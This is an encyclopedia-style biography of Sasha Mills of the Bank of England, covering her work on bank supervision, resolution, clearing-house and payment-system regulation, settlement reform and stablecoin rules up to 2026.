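# Sasha Mills: career at the Bank of England and public statements on AI

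## Education and career up to 2023: supervision, prudential policy and bank resolution

Sasha Mills is Executive Director for Financial Market Infrastructure at the Bank of England (the Bank), the UK's central bank. She leads the supervision of the country's systemic payment systems, clearing houses and securities depositories, and has worked in central banking and financial regulation for more than thirty years. She previously ran the Bank's work on failing banks. Before that, she was a policy director at the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers for safety and soundness. Since 2024, she has made short remarks about artificial intelligence in speeches and interviews on other subjects.

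### What the post covers

Financial market infrastructure (FMI) means the systems that settle, record or clear payments, securities trades and derivatives. The Bank of England's biography of Christina Segal-Knowles, who previously held the post, describes the job as supervising the firms that make payments possible, keep records of who owns bonds and shares, and help people in financial markets manage risk.

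A payment system moves money between banks. When a tenant sends £900 in rent to a landlord who uses a different bank, the tenant's bank takes £900 off the tenant's balance and sends a message through Faster Payments, the UK system for instant transfers. The landlord's bank adds £900 to the landlord's balance within seconds. The tenant's bank then owes the landlord's bank £900, and the banks settle what they owe through their accounts at the Bank of England. If the system stopped, customers of healthy banks could not pay their rent.

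A central counterparty (CCP) is a clearing house that becomes buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer. Suppose banks A and B agree an interest-rate swap, in which A pays B a fixed rate of interest for ten years in return for a floating one. Once they submit the trade for clearing, the CCP replaces it with two contracts, one with A and one with B. If A fails in the third year, B continues to receive its payments from the CCP, provided the CCP itself stays solvent. The CCP has to replace A's side of the trade at the market price at the time, and it covers any loss first from A's margin, the collateral it collected from A for this purpose.

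A central securities depository (CSD) records who owns securities and settles trades in them. When a pension fund buys a government bond, the CSD moves the bond into the fund's account as the money goes to the seller.

### Bank supervision under three employers

Mills studied geography at University College London and then took a postgraduate qualification in economics at the London School of Economics, according to the European Banking Authority's undated CV, *Sasha Mills*. The public biographies give no dates for her posts before 2014. The Single Resolution Board's 2021 speaker profile, also titled *Sasha Mills*, credits her with thirty years' knowledge of financial markets, which suggests her career began around 1991.

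According to her CV, Mills's early work included government bond operations, risk management, financial stability and the supervision of major UK banks. She also set up the function that checks the quality of the supervisors' work. Private Banker International, reporting her promotion in 2014, said she had held supervision and risk posts at the Bank before 1998, then at the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then at the PRA.

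Those changes of employer follow two transfers of bank supervision, and a supervisor who stayed with the work would have changed employer both times. In 1998 the government moved supervision from the Bank to the FSA, a single regulator for banks, insurers and markets. The financial crisis of 2007–08 discredited that arrangement, and Parliament abolished the FSA. From April 2013 the PRA, inside the Bank, supervised banks and insurers for safety and soundness, while a separate Financial Conduct Authority regulated how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

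At the PRA, Mills became Head of Banking Supervision and Prudential Support. Her staff gave policy, technical and analytical help to front-line supervisors, the PRA's board and the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank committee that looks for risks to the whole financial system. She has said little in public about these years. In an interview with the European Association of CCP Clearing Houses, Mondo Visione's *EACH’s Women In Clearing Series* (2026), she recalled that early in her career she was often the only woman in meetings and found it hard to feel included. According to her official biography, the Bank of England's *Sasha Mills*, she worked part-time for a significant part of her career and advocates flexible working.

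### Policy for banks and insurers, 2014 to 2018

Mark Carney, then governor, launched a three-year strategic plan in March 2014 to join the Bank's monetary, supervisory and market functions into what he called "One Bank". The plan created a layer of directors just below the executive directors. Mills became Director for cross-cutting prudential policy, which applied to both banks and insurers, while Vicky Saporta took charge of the separate capital and liquidity regimes. In the same round of appointments, David Bailey became director for the supervision of financial market infrastructures, the field that Mills now heads.

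Much of her brief was to turn the lessons of the crisis into rules. "Structural reform" chiefly meant ring-fencing, which Bailey described in a later speech as the separation of core retail banking from certain wholesale and investment activities within the same group. It was meant to protect household deposits from trading losses. Governance and individual accountability meant the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, in force since 2016. The PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) explains that the regime requires firms to identify their senior decision-makers, who are then personally accountable for their areas. Mills's remit also included remuneration (how firms reward the people who take risks) and disclosure (what firms must publish about themselves).

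The CV also lists accounting policy, economic impact analysis and the Financial Policy Committee's priorities on ending "too big to fail", the problem that governments feel bound to rescue banks whose collapse would do too much damage. The biographies list Mills's areas of responsibility but do not attribute any particular rule to her, so it is hard to judge how much she contributed to the design of these reforms.

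Mills also served as the UK's alternate member on the two governing boards of the European Banking Authority, the European Union agency that drafts common rules for banks. An alternate stands in for a country's principal member. The UK was still in the EU, so rules agreed there applied to British banks. By the end of this period, her title had expanded to Director of Cross Cutting and Insurance Policy.

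### Bank resolution, 2018 to 2022

Mills moved to the Bank's Resolution Directorate in 2018 and became its executive director. Her predecessor, Andrew Gracie, held the post until December of that year, according to his Bank biography. In a resolution, the authorities manage the failure of a bank or CCP in an orderly way, without a general crisis or a taxpayer bailout. The UK had no such procedure in 2007–08. Ministers could either let a large bank collapse, which would cut customers off from their money, or rescue it, and they spent £137 billion of public money stabilising banks. The Banking Act 2009 gave the Bank the power to resolve failing banks.

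According to the Bank of England's guide to the regime (2023), a resolution begins with the PRA judging whether a bank is failing or likely to fail. The Bank, as resolution authority, then judges whether any action is reasonably likely to bring about a recovery. If none is, it considers whether the public interest justifies using its special powers. For many small banks it does not, so they go into a modified form of insolvency, and the national deposit protection scheme pays insured depositors or moves their accounts elsewhere. Before the Bank uses its powers, an independent valuer must assess what the failing bank owns and owes.

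Small and medium-sized banks that provide many people with current accounts would probably be sold to a private buyer. If no buyer is ready, the Bank can hold the business in a temporary "bridge bank". The largest banks are too big to sell over a weekend, so the plan for them is a "bail-in".

In a simplified example, a bank has £100 billion of assets, funded by £85 billion of deposits, £9 billion of bonds and £6 billion of shareholders' money. It loses £8 billion, so its remaining £92 billion of assets no longer cover the £94 billion it owes to depositors and bondholders. The Bank of England writes the shares down to nothing, which absorbs £6 billion of the loss, and cuts the bonds by the remaining £2 billion. It then converts the other £7 billion of bonds into new shares. The bank now has £92 billion of assets, £85 billion of deposits and £7 billion of capital. The former bondholders own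 it, and depositors have lost nothing.

The Bank would try to do this between a Friday evening and a Monday morning, so that branches and payment services open as usual. Within a month, the failed bank must produce a plan to fix what caused its failure. Investors who lose more than they would have in an ordinary insolvency are entitled to compensation. In 2023 the Bank expected to use bail-in for banks with balance sheets above a threshold of £15 billion to £25 billion. Since January 2026, banks with more than £40 billion of assets should expect a bail-in strategy, and the Bank decides case by case for those with between £25 billion and £40 billion (Smith, 2026, *Planning to fail*).

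### The Resolvability Assessment Framework

A bail-in fails if the bank has too few bonds to convert or cannot produce reliable figures over a weekend. In 2019, when Mills was in charge of the directorate, the Bank of England introduced the Resolvability Assessment Framework, which makes banks responsible for removing such obstacles in advance. Ruth Smith, then a head of division in the directorate and now its executive director, led the framework's design and implementation, according to the Bank of England's *Ruth Smith*.

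Under the framework a bank must be able to achieve three outcomes:

- It has enough financial resources to absorb its losses, rebuild its capital and meet its payments during a resolution.
- It can keep doing business throughout, and can restructure afterwards.
- It can co-ordinate its own staff and communicate with the authorities and markets.

Banks with more than £50 billion of retail deposits must assess themselves against these outcomes and publish a summary every two years. The Bank of England also publishes its own view of each bank. A named senior manager must be accountable for the work under the accountability regime, which had been part of Mills's previous brief.

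Because of Covid-19, the authorities delayed the banks' first reports by a year, to October 2021. MLex's *UK banks ‘not yet sufficiently prepared’ for resolution assessments, BOE letter says* (2021) reports that Dave Ramsden, the deputy governor responsible for resolution, wrote to bank chiefs in February 2021 that they were generally not ready for the exercise. That July, Ramsden (2021) referred to a commitment to Parliament that the major banks should be resolvable by 2022, which left the Bank little room for further delay.

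The Bank of England published the results on 10 June 2022 in *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2022). It found that any of the eight major banks could enter resolution safely, staying open while investors took the first losses. The eight reported over £500 billion of resources that could absorb losses and rebuild capital. The Bank graded the remaining problems by severity. A "deficiency" is likely to impede a resolution, a "shortcoming" may impede one, and an "area for further enhancement" is milder than either. The Bank found no deficiencies, but three banks had shortcomings and six had areas for enhancement.

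| Bank | Financial resources | Continuity and restructuring | Co-ordination and communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | Enhancement: valuations | Enhancement: restructuring plans | No material issue |
| HSBC | Shortcoming: funding. Enhancement: valuations | Shortcomings: restructuring plans, access to FMIs | Enhancement |
| Lloyds | Shortcoming: funding | No material issue | No material issue |
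| Nationwide | Enhancement: funding | No material issue | No material issue |
| NatWest | Enhancement: funding | Enhancement: records of critical services | No material issue |
| Santander UK | No material issue | No material issue | No material issue |
| Standard Chartered | Shortcomings: funding, valuations | Shortcoming: restructuring plans | Enhancement |
| Virgin Money UK | Enhancement: funding, valuations | Enhancement: restructuring plans | Enhancement |

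The Bank warned against ranking the banks by these grades, since a global group such as HSBC faces a harder task than a domestic building society. Six of the eight had some weakness under "funding", which covers a bank's ability to forecast the cash and collateral it would need and have during a resolution. Many relied on their everyday systems to make these forecasts.

The reassuring headline rests on limited evidence. Bank of England staff reviewed documents supplied by the banks but did not test the banks' capabilities directly, and the banks' own testing varied in quality. The UK had never put a large bank through resolution, and the Bank's only two resolutions had been of far smaller institutions. The follow-up two years later, after Mills had left the directorate, suggests that the exercise led banks to fix the problems it found. By then only Standard Chartered had shortcomings, according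 to City AM's *Biggest UK lenders including Natwest, Lloyds and Nationwide could fail safely*.

One finding, relevant to Mills's next job, was that when banks asked payment systems and clearing houses how they would react to a resolution, some answers came late or lacked detail. A bank in resolution can keep serving customers only if these financial market infrastructures (FMIs) continue to deal with it, and they keep some discretion to end its membership. HSBC had a narrower shortcoming in this area, which was that it had no central record of its dealings with less critical FMIs.

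### International work and departure

Large banks operate across borders, so much of the work of preparing for their failure was diplomatic. Mills was a leading member of the resolution steering group of the Financial Stability Board, the international body that sets standards for handling failing banks, and chaired the group's banking subcommittee. She also oversaw exercises in which senior officials from several countries rehearsed the failure of a cross-border bank.

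Mills spoke in public less often than Ramsden, who wrote the foreword to the 2022 assessment. Ramsden also gave a speech on the subject, *The UK's progress on resolvability* (2021), and thanked Mills, among others, for comments. The Single Resolution Board, which does the equivalent job for the euro area's largest banks, lists her in connection with its October 2021 conference. When the assessment came out, the Bank of England released a video in which Mills introduced the findings and explained how to read them.

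On 16 September 2022 the Court of Directors, the Bank's governing board, closed an internal evaluation of the resolution arrangements and thanked Mills, whom the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Court of Directors* (2022) call the "outgoing" executive director. The minutes describe resolution as by then "a mature directorate" that had substantially built up its capacity and skills. In October, Court approved Melanie Beaman as her successor (Bank of England, 2022). Mills moved to the FMI post, and by May 2023 she was helping to brief Court on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value in a currency.

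## Supervising payment systems and clearing houses since 2023

Mills probably took over the supervision of financial market infrastructure (FMI) in 2023, since Ruth Smith became acting head of resolution that year, according to the Bank of England. The Bank's biographies do not give the date Mills took over. She appears to have succeeded Christina Segal-Knowles.

### The directorate and its committees

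Mills supervises a small number of very large firms. In 2023 the UK had three central counterparties (CCPs), each part of a bigger group. In *Financial Market Infrastructure (FMI) regulation in a changing world*, Mills (2025) told the firms' chairs and chief executives that CCPs clear contracts worth trillions of pounds "day in, day out". Euroclear UK & International, the country's central securities depository (CSD), settles nearly a trillion pounds of securities transactions. Mills pointed out that these firms concentrate risk while managing it. The largest banks clear through the same few CCPs, so a failure at one could hit many of them on the same day.

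The Financial Market Infrastructure Committee, which Parliament created to replace an internal board, governs the Bank's regulation of these firms, so the Bank's policies on them are collective decisions. Mills leads the directorate that prepares these policies and explains them to the industry. The Bank of England's *Diary List for Sasha Mills* includes eleven of the committee's meetings between February and November 2024, one of them held jointly with the Financial Policy Committee.

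Mills also represents the Bank on the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, where central banks agree standards for payment, clearing and settlement systems. She attends its joint meetings with the International Organization of Securities Commissions, the global body for securities regulators. According to her official biography, she plays a leading part in international policy on margin, the collateral that CCPs collect from their members.

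### What the 2023 Act changed

Until recently, most of the detailed requirements for UK clearing houses came from UK EMIR, a European Union regulation on derivatives that the UK kept after Brexit. Changing them often required new legislation. From January 2024, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 let the Bank write its own rules for clearing houses and central securities depositories. In *Clearing in the 2020s*, a speech to the derivatives industry's trade body, Mills (2023) argued that the Bank could now respond to new risks without delay.

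She also set out the limits on this power. The Bank must publish a cost-benefit analysis of its proposed rules, and an independent panel reviews some of these analyses. The Bank must also consider how a rule would affect financial stability in every country where a UK CCP or CSD provides services, without favouring one country over another. Mills gave the example of Sweden, whose financial markets depend on services from LCH, a clearing house in London.

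The Act also gave the Bank more tools for resolving a failing CCP, which extended the work Mills had led in her previous post. As with banks, creditors left worse off than they would have been in an insolvency can claim compensation, wherever they are based. The comparison assumes the CCP has already used its own recovery measures, such as passing some of its losses to members.

The Bank also gained a secondary objective, to facilitate innovation in the services of central counterparties (CCPs) and central securities depositories (CSDs). Financial stability remains the primary objective. Mills said in 2023 that "we at the Bank will not lower standards", and described the new objective as a recognition that innovation can make the system more efficient and resilient.

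The Bank has made it easier for new firms to start. Mills (2025), in *From new ideas to new market structures*, explained that a founder would once have had to raise the money, hire the staff and build the whole system before handling any transactions. Under the newer approach, a firm can open with tight limits on its business and meet the full requirements as it grows. Wraight (2026), in *Bank of England finalises mobilisation regime letting new clearing houses trade*, reported that the Bank settled the version for clearing houses in November 2026 with only minor changes and expects it to start by the end of March 2027.

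The Bank has also written ten Fundamental Rules, broad outcomes that FMIs must achieve, modelled on those the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) applies to banks. They took effect in July 2026. One theme is that an FMI should manage the risks it creates for the rest of the financial system. Linklaters' *The countdown begins* notes that, under the final guidance, an FMI may put its own resilience first when managing these risks. For example, a CCP could still collect the collateral it needs, even if that meant a large payment for its members.

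The innovation objective does not yet cover payment systems. The Treasury announced in August that it would extend the objective to systemic payment systems, including those that use stablecoins (*Ministers to boost innovation in payments with new objective*, 2026). The House of Lords has since agreed the amendment, and Linklaters expects the change to take effect after the bill becomes law, probably in 2027 (*Bank of England to receive new objective to support payments innovation*).

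### Operational resilience

On 30 April 2024, Mills asked an audience at the London Institute of Banking and Finance to imagine the chief executive of a payment system phoning at seven in the morning to say that its technology had failed and it could not process new payments. In this scenario, nobody yet knew the cause, and customers around the country could not pay for their coffee. Mills said she would want the chief executive to know which services were down and what they depended on, and to have a tested plan for restoring them.

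The Bank assumes in its operational resilience policy that prevention will not stop every disruption. An FMI must identify the services whose failure could threaten financial stability and set an "impact tolerance" for each, which is the most disruption the service could suffer before putting stability at risk. It then maps the people, technology and suppliers behind the service, and tests whether the service could recover within the tolerance in "extreme but plausible" scenarios. The Bank gave FMIs until March 2025 to show that their services could recover within these tolerances.

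A payment system might set a tolerance of eight hours for an outage, because a longer one would leave wages unpaid and house purchases incomplete. If it rehearses a cyberattack on both of its data centres and finds that recovery takes fourteen hours, the operator has to cut recovery to within eight hours, perhaps with a third site or a faster way of rebuilding its records. The Bank leaves the choice of technology to the operator but expects it to check restored data before using it, since restarting with the wrong balances could do further damage.

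Less than a year before the deadline, Mills said many FMIs still had considerable work to do. She wanted tests that were more realistic than tabletop discussions, and more involvement from the banks and suppliers that would have to take part in a real recovery. She also addressed the parent companies. An FMI may bring in only a small part of an international group's revenue, giving the group little commercial reason to invest in it, even though UK markets depend on its services. Reuters' *Bank of England tells payment firms to step up disruption mitigation plans* (2024) reported the speech as a demand that firms work much harder. In February 2025, weeks before the deadline, Mills said more work remained and announced plans for detailed guidance on cyber resilience.

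If several banks and payment systems use the same cloud provider, one fault can stop all of them, and no single customer can see or control the combined exposure. The 2023 Act therefore allowed regulators to oversee "critical third parties" directly. The Treasury decides which companies to designate, usually on the regulators' recommendation. The regulators had launched the regime by early 2025 but began overseeing the first designated companies only on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* names them as the UK or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies must identify and manage risks to the services on which the financial system relies. Mills had stressed in 2024 that FMIs would remain responsible for their own resilience under the regime.

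### Why margin calls can worsen a crisis

Clearing houses (CCPs) performed well in the 2008 crisis. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the collateral they held made it fairly easy to deal with the losses on its cleared derivatives, while creditors spent years dealing with the uncleared ones. Mills has cited this contrast as a reason CCPs now have a central place. Collateral can also cause trouble when a market is falling but no one has yet defaulted.

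CCPs collect two kinds of margin. Variation margin covers losses that have already happened, and the CCP passes it on to the members whose positions gained value. Initial margin covers the further losses a CCP might suffer while closing out a failed member's positions, so it rises when prices become more volatile.

Suppose a fund holds £100 million of share-index futures, contracts that gain or lose value with the stock market, and has posted initial margin of 5%, or £5 million. Shares fall by 4% in a day, so the fund owes £4 million in variation margin. The CCP also raises initial margin to 8% of a position now worth £96 million, which adds about £2.7 million. The fund must find about £6.7 million in cash at short notice. If it and many others sell shares to raise the money, prices fall again and the CCP asks for more margin. Regulators call this "procyclicality".

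A central counterparty (CCP) cannot just leave margin unchanged, because losses from a default might then exceed the collateral it holds. It can collect a little more in calm periods to reduce later demands, but its members pay for that buffer every day. In its *Draft supervisory statement on CCP margin*, the Bank of England asks CCPs to limit destabilising changes only as far as is "practicable and prudent".

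Margin transparency does not change the size of the call but is meant to make it less of a surprise. With a simulator, the fund could enter a 4% fall in shares, see roughly what the CCP would demand, and keep that much cash available. This helps only if the fund chooses a severe enough scenario and accepts the lower return on cash.

In April 2025, after the United States announced new trade tariffs, variation margin requirements at central counterparties (CCPs) rose by 149%. The Bank of England's governor told the chancellor in a letter that members met the calls. This is good evidence that members had enough cash then, but weaker evidence about the CCPs' margin models, because variation margin follows market prices and would have risen under any model.

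### The new rulebook for clearing houses

The Bank of England's *Ensuring the resilience of CCPs* (July 2025) proposed moving most of UK EMIR into the Bank's own rules unchanged, with material changes in seven areas, including margin transparency, simpler approval of new products and models, and better arrangements for moving clients to another clearing member when their own fails. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden signed the foreword. In a Risk.net article, *The Bank of England's four pillars for a new CCP rule book*, Mills promoted the proposals and asked for views on margin transparency, a broader range of collateral and support for innovation.

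The Bank proposed that clearing houses put a second slice of their own capital at risk when a member fails, so that their owners would have more to lose from poor risk management. European clearing houses objected to this requirement, known as the "second skin in the game". Suppose a failed member leaves a loss of £500 million, and its own margin and default fund contribution cover £400 million. The clearing house then loses a first slice of its capital, say £20 million. Without a second slice, the remaining £80 million falls on the default fund, to which the surviving members have contributed. The second slice would stand alongside that fund and absorb part of the £80 million.

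In a response published by Mondo Visione, the clearing houses argued that the first slice already gives them this incentive. If the Bank went ahead, they wanted it to follow the EU's version of the rule instead of its own flat rate of 25%. Clearing houses have an interest in holding less capital, but their members, many of them banks, want the clearing house to contribute more because that protects their own money.

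The clearing houses also criticised a proposal to treat a 5% change in a service's total initial margin as a sign of a material change. They said ordinary market movements can shift the total by more than that when the model has not changed.

The global trade body for exchanges, WFE (2025), warned that publishing the mathematics and parameters of margin models would expose CCPs' intellectual property and discourage them from improving the models. It asked the Bank to accept high-level summaries and questioned the cost-benefit analysis. The argument for secrecy has some merit, but users need to know how quickly a model reacts to volatility to prepare for margin calls.

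The Bank published near-final rules in November 2026 and made concessions on several points. *Bank of England eases CCP capital and margin plans* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Bank kept the second skin-in-the-game requirement but lowered the percentage. CCPs must hold the full amount by 1 April 2028, with no interim stage. They need only publish a high-level description of the parts of a model that affect how margin responds to markets, much as the exchanges had asked. They must give clients access to a simulator on request where feasible, and must indicate what margin they might call in a range of stress scenarios.

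These rules are softer than the 2025 proposals, but they still add a layer of capital and new disclosure duties to the regime the UK inherited. On these points the Bank has kept Mills's promise not to lower standards. The Bank had hoped to publish final rules soon after the middle of 2026, but now expects to make them in the first quarter of 2027, once the Treasury has repealed the relevant parts of UK EMIR.

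### Settling trades in one day

The buyer of a UK share normally pays for it and receives it two working days after the trade (T+2). The UK, the EU and Switzerland plan to shorten this to one day (T+1) on 11 October 2027. Mills (2025), in *Innovation in UK Financial Markets*, supported the change partly because it would reduce the margin that central counterparties (CCPs) need.

Until a share trade settles, the CCP that clears it bears the risk that the buyer fails. The CCP would still have to pay the seller, and might then have to sell the shares for less than it paid. For example, a clearing member that buys £10 million of shares every day would have £20 million of unsettled purchases at the close of business under T+2, and £10 million under T+1. If the CCP requires margin of 5%, moving to T+1 reduces the member's requirement from £1 million to £500,000.

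Most members buy on some days and sell on others, so trades from different days partly cancel out and the saving is smaller. If a member's net trades on successive days are unrelated, its typical unsettled position grows with the square root of the number of days. Settling in one day instead of two then cuts the position, and the margin on it, by about 29%.

Mills estimated that the UK change might release "on the order of £1 billion" of margin, which firms could put to other uses. This would be a one-time release. According to a footnote to the speech, the Bank took the margin posted for clearing UK shares and applied the approximate percentage fall seen in another jurisdiction that had made the same move. Mills gave neither figure, but a fall of a quarter, for instance, would imply that firms had posted about £4 billion. The estimate is best read as a rough indication of scale, because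 it assumes that UK trading resembles the other market's and would vary with volatility.

To get this benefit, firms have to complete the same work in half the time. Mills singled out investors in distant time zones, who often need to exchange currency as well as settle the trade. She also said that many firms still prepare settlement instructions by hand and in different formats, which can make trades fail. She urged boards to pay for automation and test it well before the change, because a rise in failed trades would undermine the benefits.

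## Digital assets: from the 2024 sandbox to the 2026 rules

When an investor buys a bond, the broker, the custodian and the central securities depository (CSD) each keep a separate record of the trade, and staff have to reconcile them. Tokenisation means representing an asset, such as a bond or a deposit, as a transferable digital token. The token is usually recorded on a distributed ledger, a record that many computers share. Blockchain is the best-known form of distributed ledger technology (DLT). A token can also carry a "smart contract", instructions that run automatically, for example to pay interest on a fixed date.

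In May 2024, Mills spoke at City Week, a London finance conference, about the Bank of England's plans for testing this technology. In October, she said in *Innovation in Digital Assets in the Financial System and the Bank* (Mills, 2024) that unbacked crypto took the headlines, but that the underlying technology might have the more lasting benefit for markets. In November, she compared tokenisation in *Beyond faster horses* (Mills, 2024) to the production lines that made cars affordable. She added that some of the new technology might not work, and that mass adoption could be many years away.

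Her only figure for the savings came from JP Morgan, which had reported that a blockchain-based lending application cut operational costs by 56%. The bank was describing its own product, so the figure is weak evidence of what a whole market would save.

### How a tokenised bond trade settles

Suppose a pension fund agrees to buy £5 million of a tokenised bond from an insurer. The bond is on a distributed ledger, but the money is in the accounts that banks hold at the Bank of England, in its Real-Time Gross Settlement (RTGS) system. If the insurer handed over the token first and the buyer's bank then failed, the insurer could lose £5 million. The Bank is building a "synchronisation" service to link the two sides. In outline, it would work like this:

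1. The ledger locks the insurer's token, so that the insurer cannot sell it to anyone else.
2. RTGS sets aside £5 million in the account of the pension fund's bank.
3. A synchronisation operator, a firm connected to both systems, confirms that the token and the money are ready.
4. The token moves to the pension fund and the money to the insurer's bank. If either is missing, neither moves.

In conventional bond trades, the bond and the money already change hands at the same moment. Synchronisation would extend that protection to assets on new ledgers. An older arrangement, the omnibus account, lets a payment operator pool its members' money in one account at the Bank and record each member's share on its own ledger. Deputy governor Breeden (2026) said in *Modernising money and markets* that a payment system had been settling tokenised trades this way since 2023. The Bank has also planned experiments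 with a third option, a wholesale central bank digital currency, which would put central bank money on a programmable ledger.

All three options keep settlement in central bank money, which carries no risk that the issuer will fail. Mills called this money "the anchor back to the state". She argued in October 2024 that if the Bank's systems could not work with the new ledgers, large payments might move to private forms of money and weaken financial stability. The Bank aims to start the synchronisation service in 2028.

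### How a firm grows inside the sandbox

The Digital Securities Sandbox (DSS), which the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run together, opened for applications around the start of October 2024. Firms in it issue, trade and settle real securities within set limits. Mills said it gave the Bank the power to "turn off" rules that hinder the new technology. The Bank had not developed regulation in a sandbox before.

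A firm passes through a series of gates, and its limits rise as it meets higher standards. Suppose a start-up passes Gate 2 and opens a depository for tokenised corporate bonds, with a limit of, say, £500 million. If its records stay accurate and it recovers well from outages, it can apply to pass Gate 3, which has stricter rules, and take on more business. A failure in the early months would affect only a small part of the market. The Bank also limits the total across all firms for each asset class, at between £4.4 billion and £28 billion.

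The Bank relaxed the design as firms commented on it. It first admitted securities in foreign currencies, because borrowers in UK markets often issue debt in several currencies. After industry meetings in 2025, it replaced the fixed limit at Gate 2 with a flexible range.

Mills was stricter about money market funds, which hold short-term debt and are treated by many investors almost as cash. She encouraged firms to test tokenised fund units in the sandbox, including as collateral. An investor facing a margin call could then hand over units instead of cashing them in, which would ease pressure on the fund. But in a severe crisis, the fund might suspend withdrawals and leave the recipient with units it could not turn into cash. Partly for this reason, she said, the Bank did not regard the units as money or as suitable for settling trades.

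### From demonstrations to use in 2025

At City Week in July 2025, Mills said it was time to move on from "one-off demonstrations of the technology" and start building a new generation of the financial system (Lambert, 2025, *Time for a “New Generation” Financial System that’s Fit for London*). According to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), she also announced that a consultation on stablecoins would follow soon.

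In Amsterdam that October, Mills spent more time on the risks. When software on a shared ledger does the work of several firms, it may be unclear who is responsible for a failure. Platforms that cannot connect with each other could split a market into small, separate parts, but bridges between platforms give attackers another way in.

Her position on stablecoins in wholesale markets, where banks and large investors trade, changed the most. In October 2024 she named them as an example of the private money that the Bank did not want to replace central bank money on a large scale. A year later the Bank was working to let sandbox firms settle trades in regulated stablecoins, and by January 2026 it was drawing up criteria for which coins to allow. This was only a change of degree, because the sandbox's limits contain the risk. In May 2026 Breeden repeated that the Bank had a low appetite for a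 significant move away from central bank money.

### What must back a systemic stablecoin

A stablecoin issuer takes a pound, issues a digital token worth a pound, and promises to pay the pound back on demand. A stablecoin is systemic if people use it widely enough in payments to matter for financial stability. The Treasury decides which issuers qualify as systemic, and the Bank and the FCA then regulate them jointly. The FCA alone oversees the rest, including coins that people use mainly to trade crypto, which is the most common use today.

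The Bank's first proposals, in November 2023, would have required issuers to keep all their backing assets on deposit at the Bank, without interest. The Bank loosened this proposal in a consultation in November 2025 and again in its policy statement of 22 June 2026, *Sterling-denominated systemic stablecoins*.

| | November 2025 proposal | June 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum on deposit at the Bank | 40% | 30% |
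| Maximum in short-term UK government debt | 60% | 70% |
| Maximum in government debt while a new systemic coin grows | 95% | 95% |
| Limit on each person's holding of a coin | £20,000 | None |
| Limit on each business's holding of a coin | £10 million, with exemptions | None |
| Limit on the total issue of a coin | None | £40 billion at first |

The deposits are meant to cover a sudden rush of redemptions, because issuers must normally repay holders within 24 hours. Government debt is safe, but a sale takes a day to settle, and an issuer that has to sell quickly may get a poor price. In Amsterdam, Mills presented the deposits as a benefit to issuers, because the Bank would in effect be "the banker" to them and they would not have to rely on the commercial banks they hoped to compete with.

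The Bank based the original 40% mainly on March 2023, when customers rushed to withdraw money from Silicon Valley Bank in the United States and holders rushed to redeem USDC, a dollar stablecoin. Respondents objected that no stablecoin backed by ordinary currency had ever lost 40% in a day. The Bank accepted that the affected banks' customers were unusually concentrated among technology companies and their investors, and that a widely used coin might have more varied holders. It settled on 30% after looking at other episodes and the liquidity rules for banks.

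Under the 2023 proposals, the issuer of a coin with £10 billion in issue would have earned nothing on its backing assets. The 2025 version would have let it hold £6 billion of government debt, earning £240 million a year if the debt yielded 4%. It can now hold £7 billion, which would earn £280 million at the same yield.

If holders redeem £1 billion, the issuer pays them from its deposits. It then has £2 billion on deposit, about 22% of the £9 billion of coins still in issue. If the share stays below 25% for more than five business days, the issuer must notify the Bank and submit a plan to restore it. To get back to 30%, it needs £2.7 billion on deposit, so it has to turn £700 million of the debt it holds into cash.

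A run of £3.5 billion in one day would use up all £3 billion of deposits. The issuer would have to borrow the other £500 million, either overnight against its government debt or from a lending facility that the Bank plans as a backstop. Under the 40% proposal, the deposits alone would have covered the run.

### Why the Bank wanted holding limits

Banks use deposits to fund loans. If customers quickly moved large sums into stablecoins, banks might cut lending to households and businesses, which rely on bank credit more in the UK than in comparable economies. Mills said in October 2025 that holding limits would reduce this risk while the Bank learned how stablecoins affected credit. She credited Governor Andrew Bailey with the underlying argument that stablecoins could weaken the link between money and lending.

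The limits would have been difficult to enforce because issuers would have needed special software or new forms of digital identity to track how much each person held, even though the rule was temporary. The Bank replaced them with the £40 billion cap on each coin, which it expects to protect lending about as well. It intends to loosen the cap and eventually remove it.

The cap has its own weaknesses. Once a coin reaches £40 billion, new buyers can get it only from existing holders, and strong demand could push its price above a pound. The Bank considers this risk manageable. The cap also applies to each coin separately, so two coins could together reach £80 billion. The Bank assumes low initial use of stablecoins in its model, and the protection would be weaker if several coins grew quickly at the same time.

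### Complaints that the Bank was slow or too strict

City AM's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns on rivals overtaking UK on innovation* reported criticism that the Bank had been slow to accept stablecoins. Andrew Bailey had told a parliamentary committee that he would need "a lot of convincing" about them, but he later softened his position under pressure from the industry and Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK. Taylor (2026), writing for a digital-assets company in June, said in *Zumo’s Daniel Taylor* that the UK was not "crypto-positive" in the way some other countries were.

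Mills gave evidence to the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee on 11 March 2026. In a report on stablecoins published on 3 June, the committee urged the Bank to reconsider the holding limits and its refusal to pay interest on issuers' deposits. The Bank conceded on the limits, though the committee was not the only influence, as Breeden had already suggested in May that a cap on each coin could serve the same purpose at lower cost.

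The Bank would not pay interest on stablecoin issuers' deposits. It pays interest on commercial banks' deposits to carry out monetary policy, and argued that stablecoins play no part in this because issuers may not lend or pay interest to holders. The ban on paying interest also gives issuers a strong reason to ask for more government debt in their backing assets, since they keep the income from it.

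Reuters' *Bank of England softens stablecoin rules in final framework* (2026) described the June changes as a response to widespread concern that the earlier proposals would hold back the sterling stablecoin market. The trade body CryptoUK welcomed the framework in *Bank of England stablecoin statement marks progress, but the viability test remains* (2026), but questioned whether it was attractive enough for firms to issue and expand sterling coins.

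The Bank replied that it had tested issuers' finances under different interest rates, sizes and costs, and had found that a business could be viable with 30% on deposit. It said a lower share would materially weaken protection against a run. Mills had said in Amsterdam that the Bank was listening to the industry but that trust in money came first. Breeden responded to the charge of slowness by saying that modernising markets took time and "should not be a botch job". Regulated coins can operate only from 2027, so neither side has results yet.

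### The three priorities for 2026

At the Tokenisation Summit on 29 January 2026, Mills named three priorities for the year: systemic stablecoins, tokenised collateral and the sandbox.

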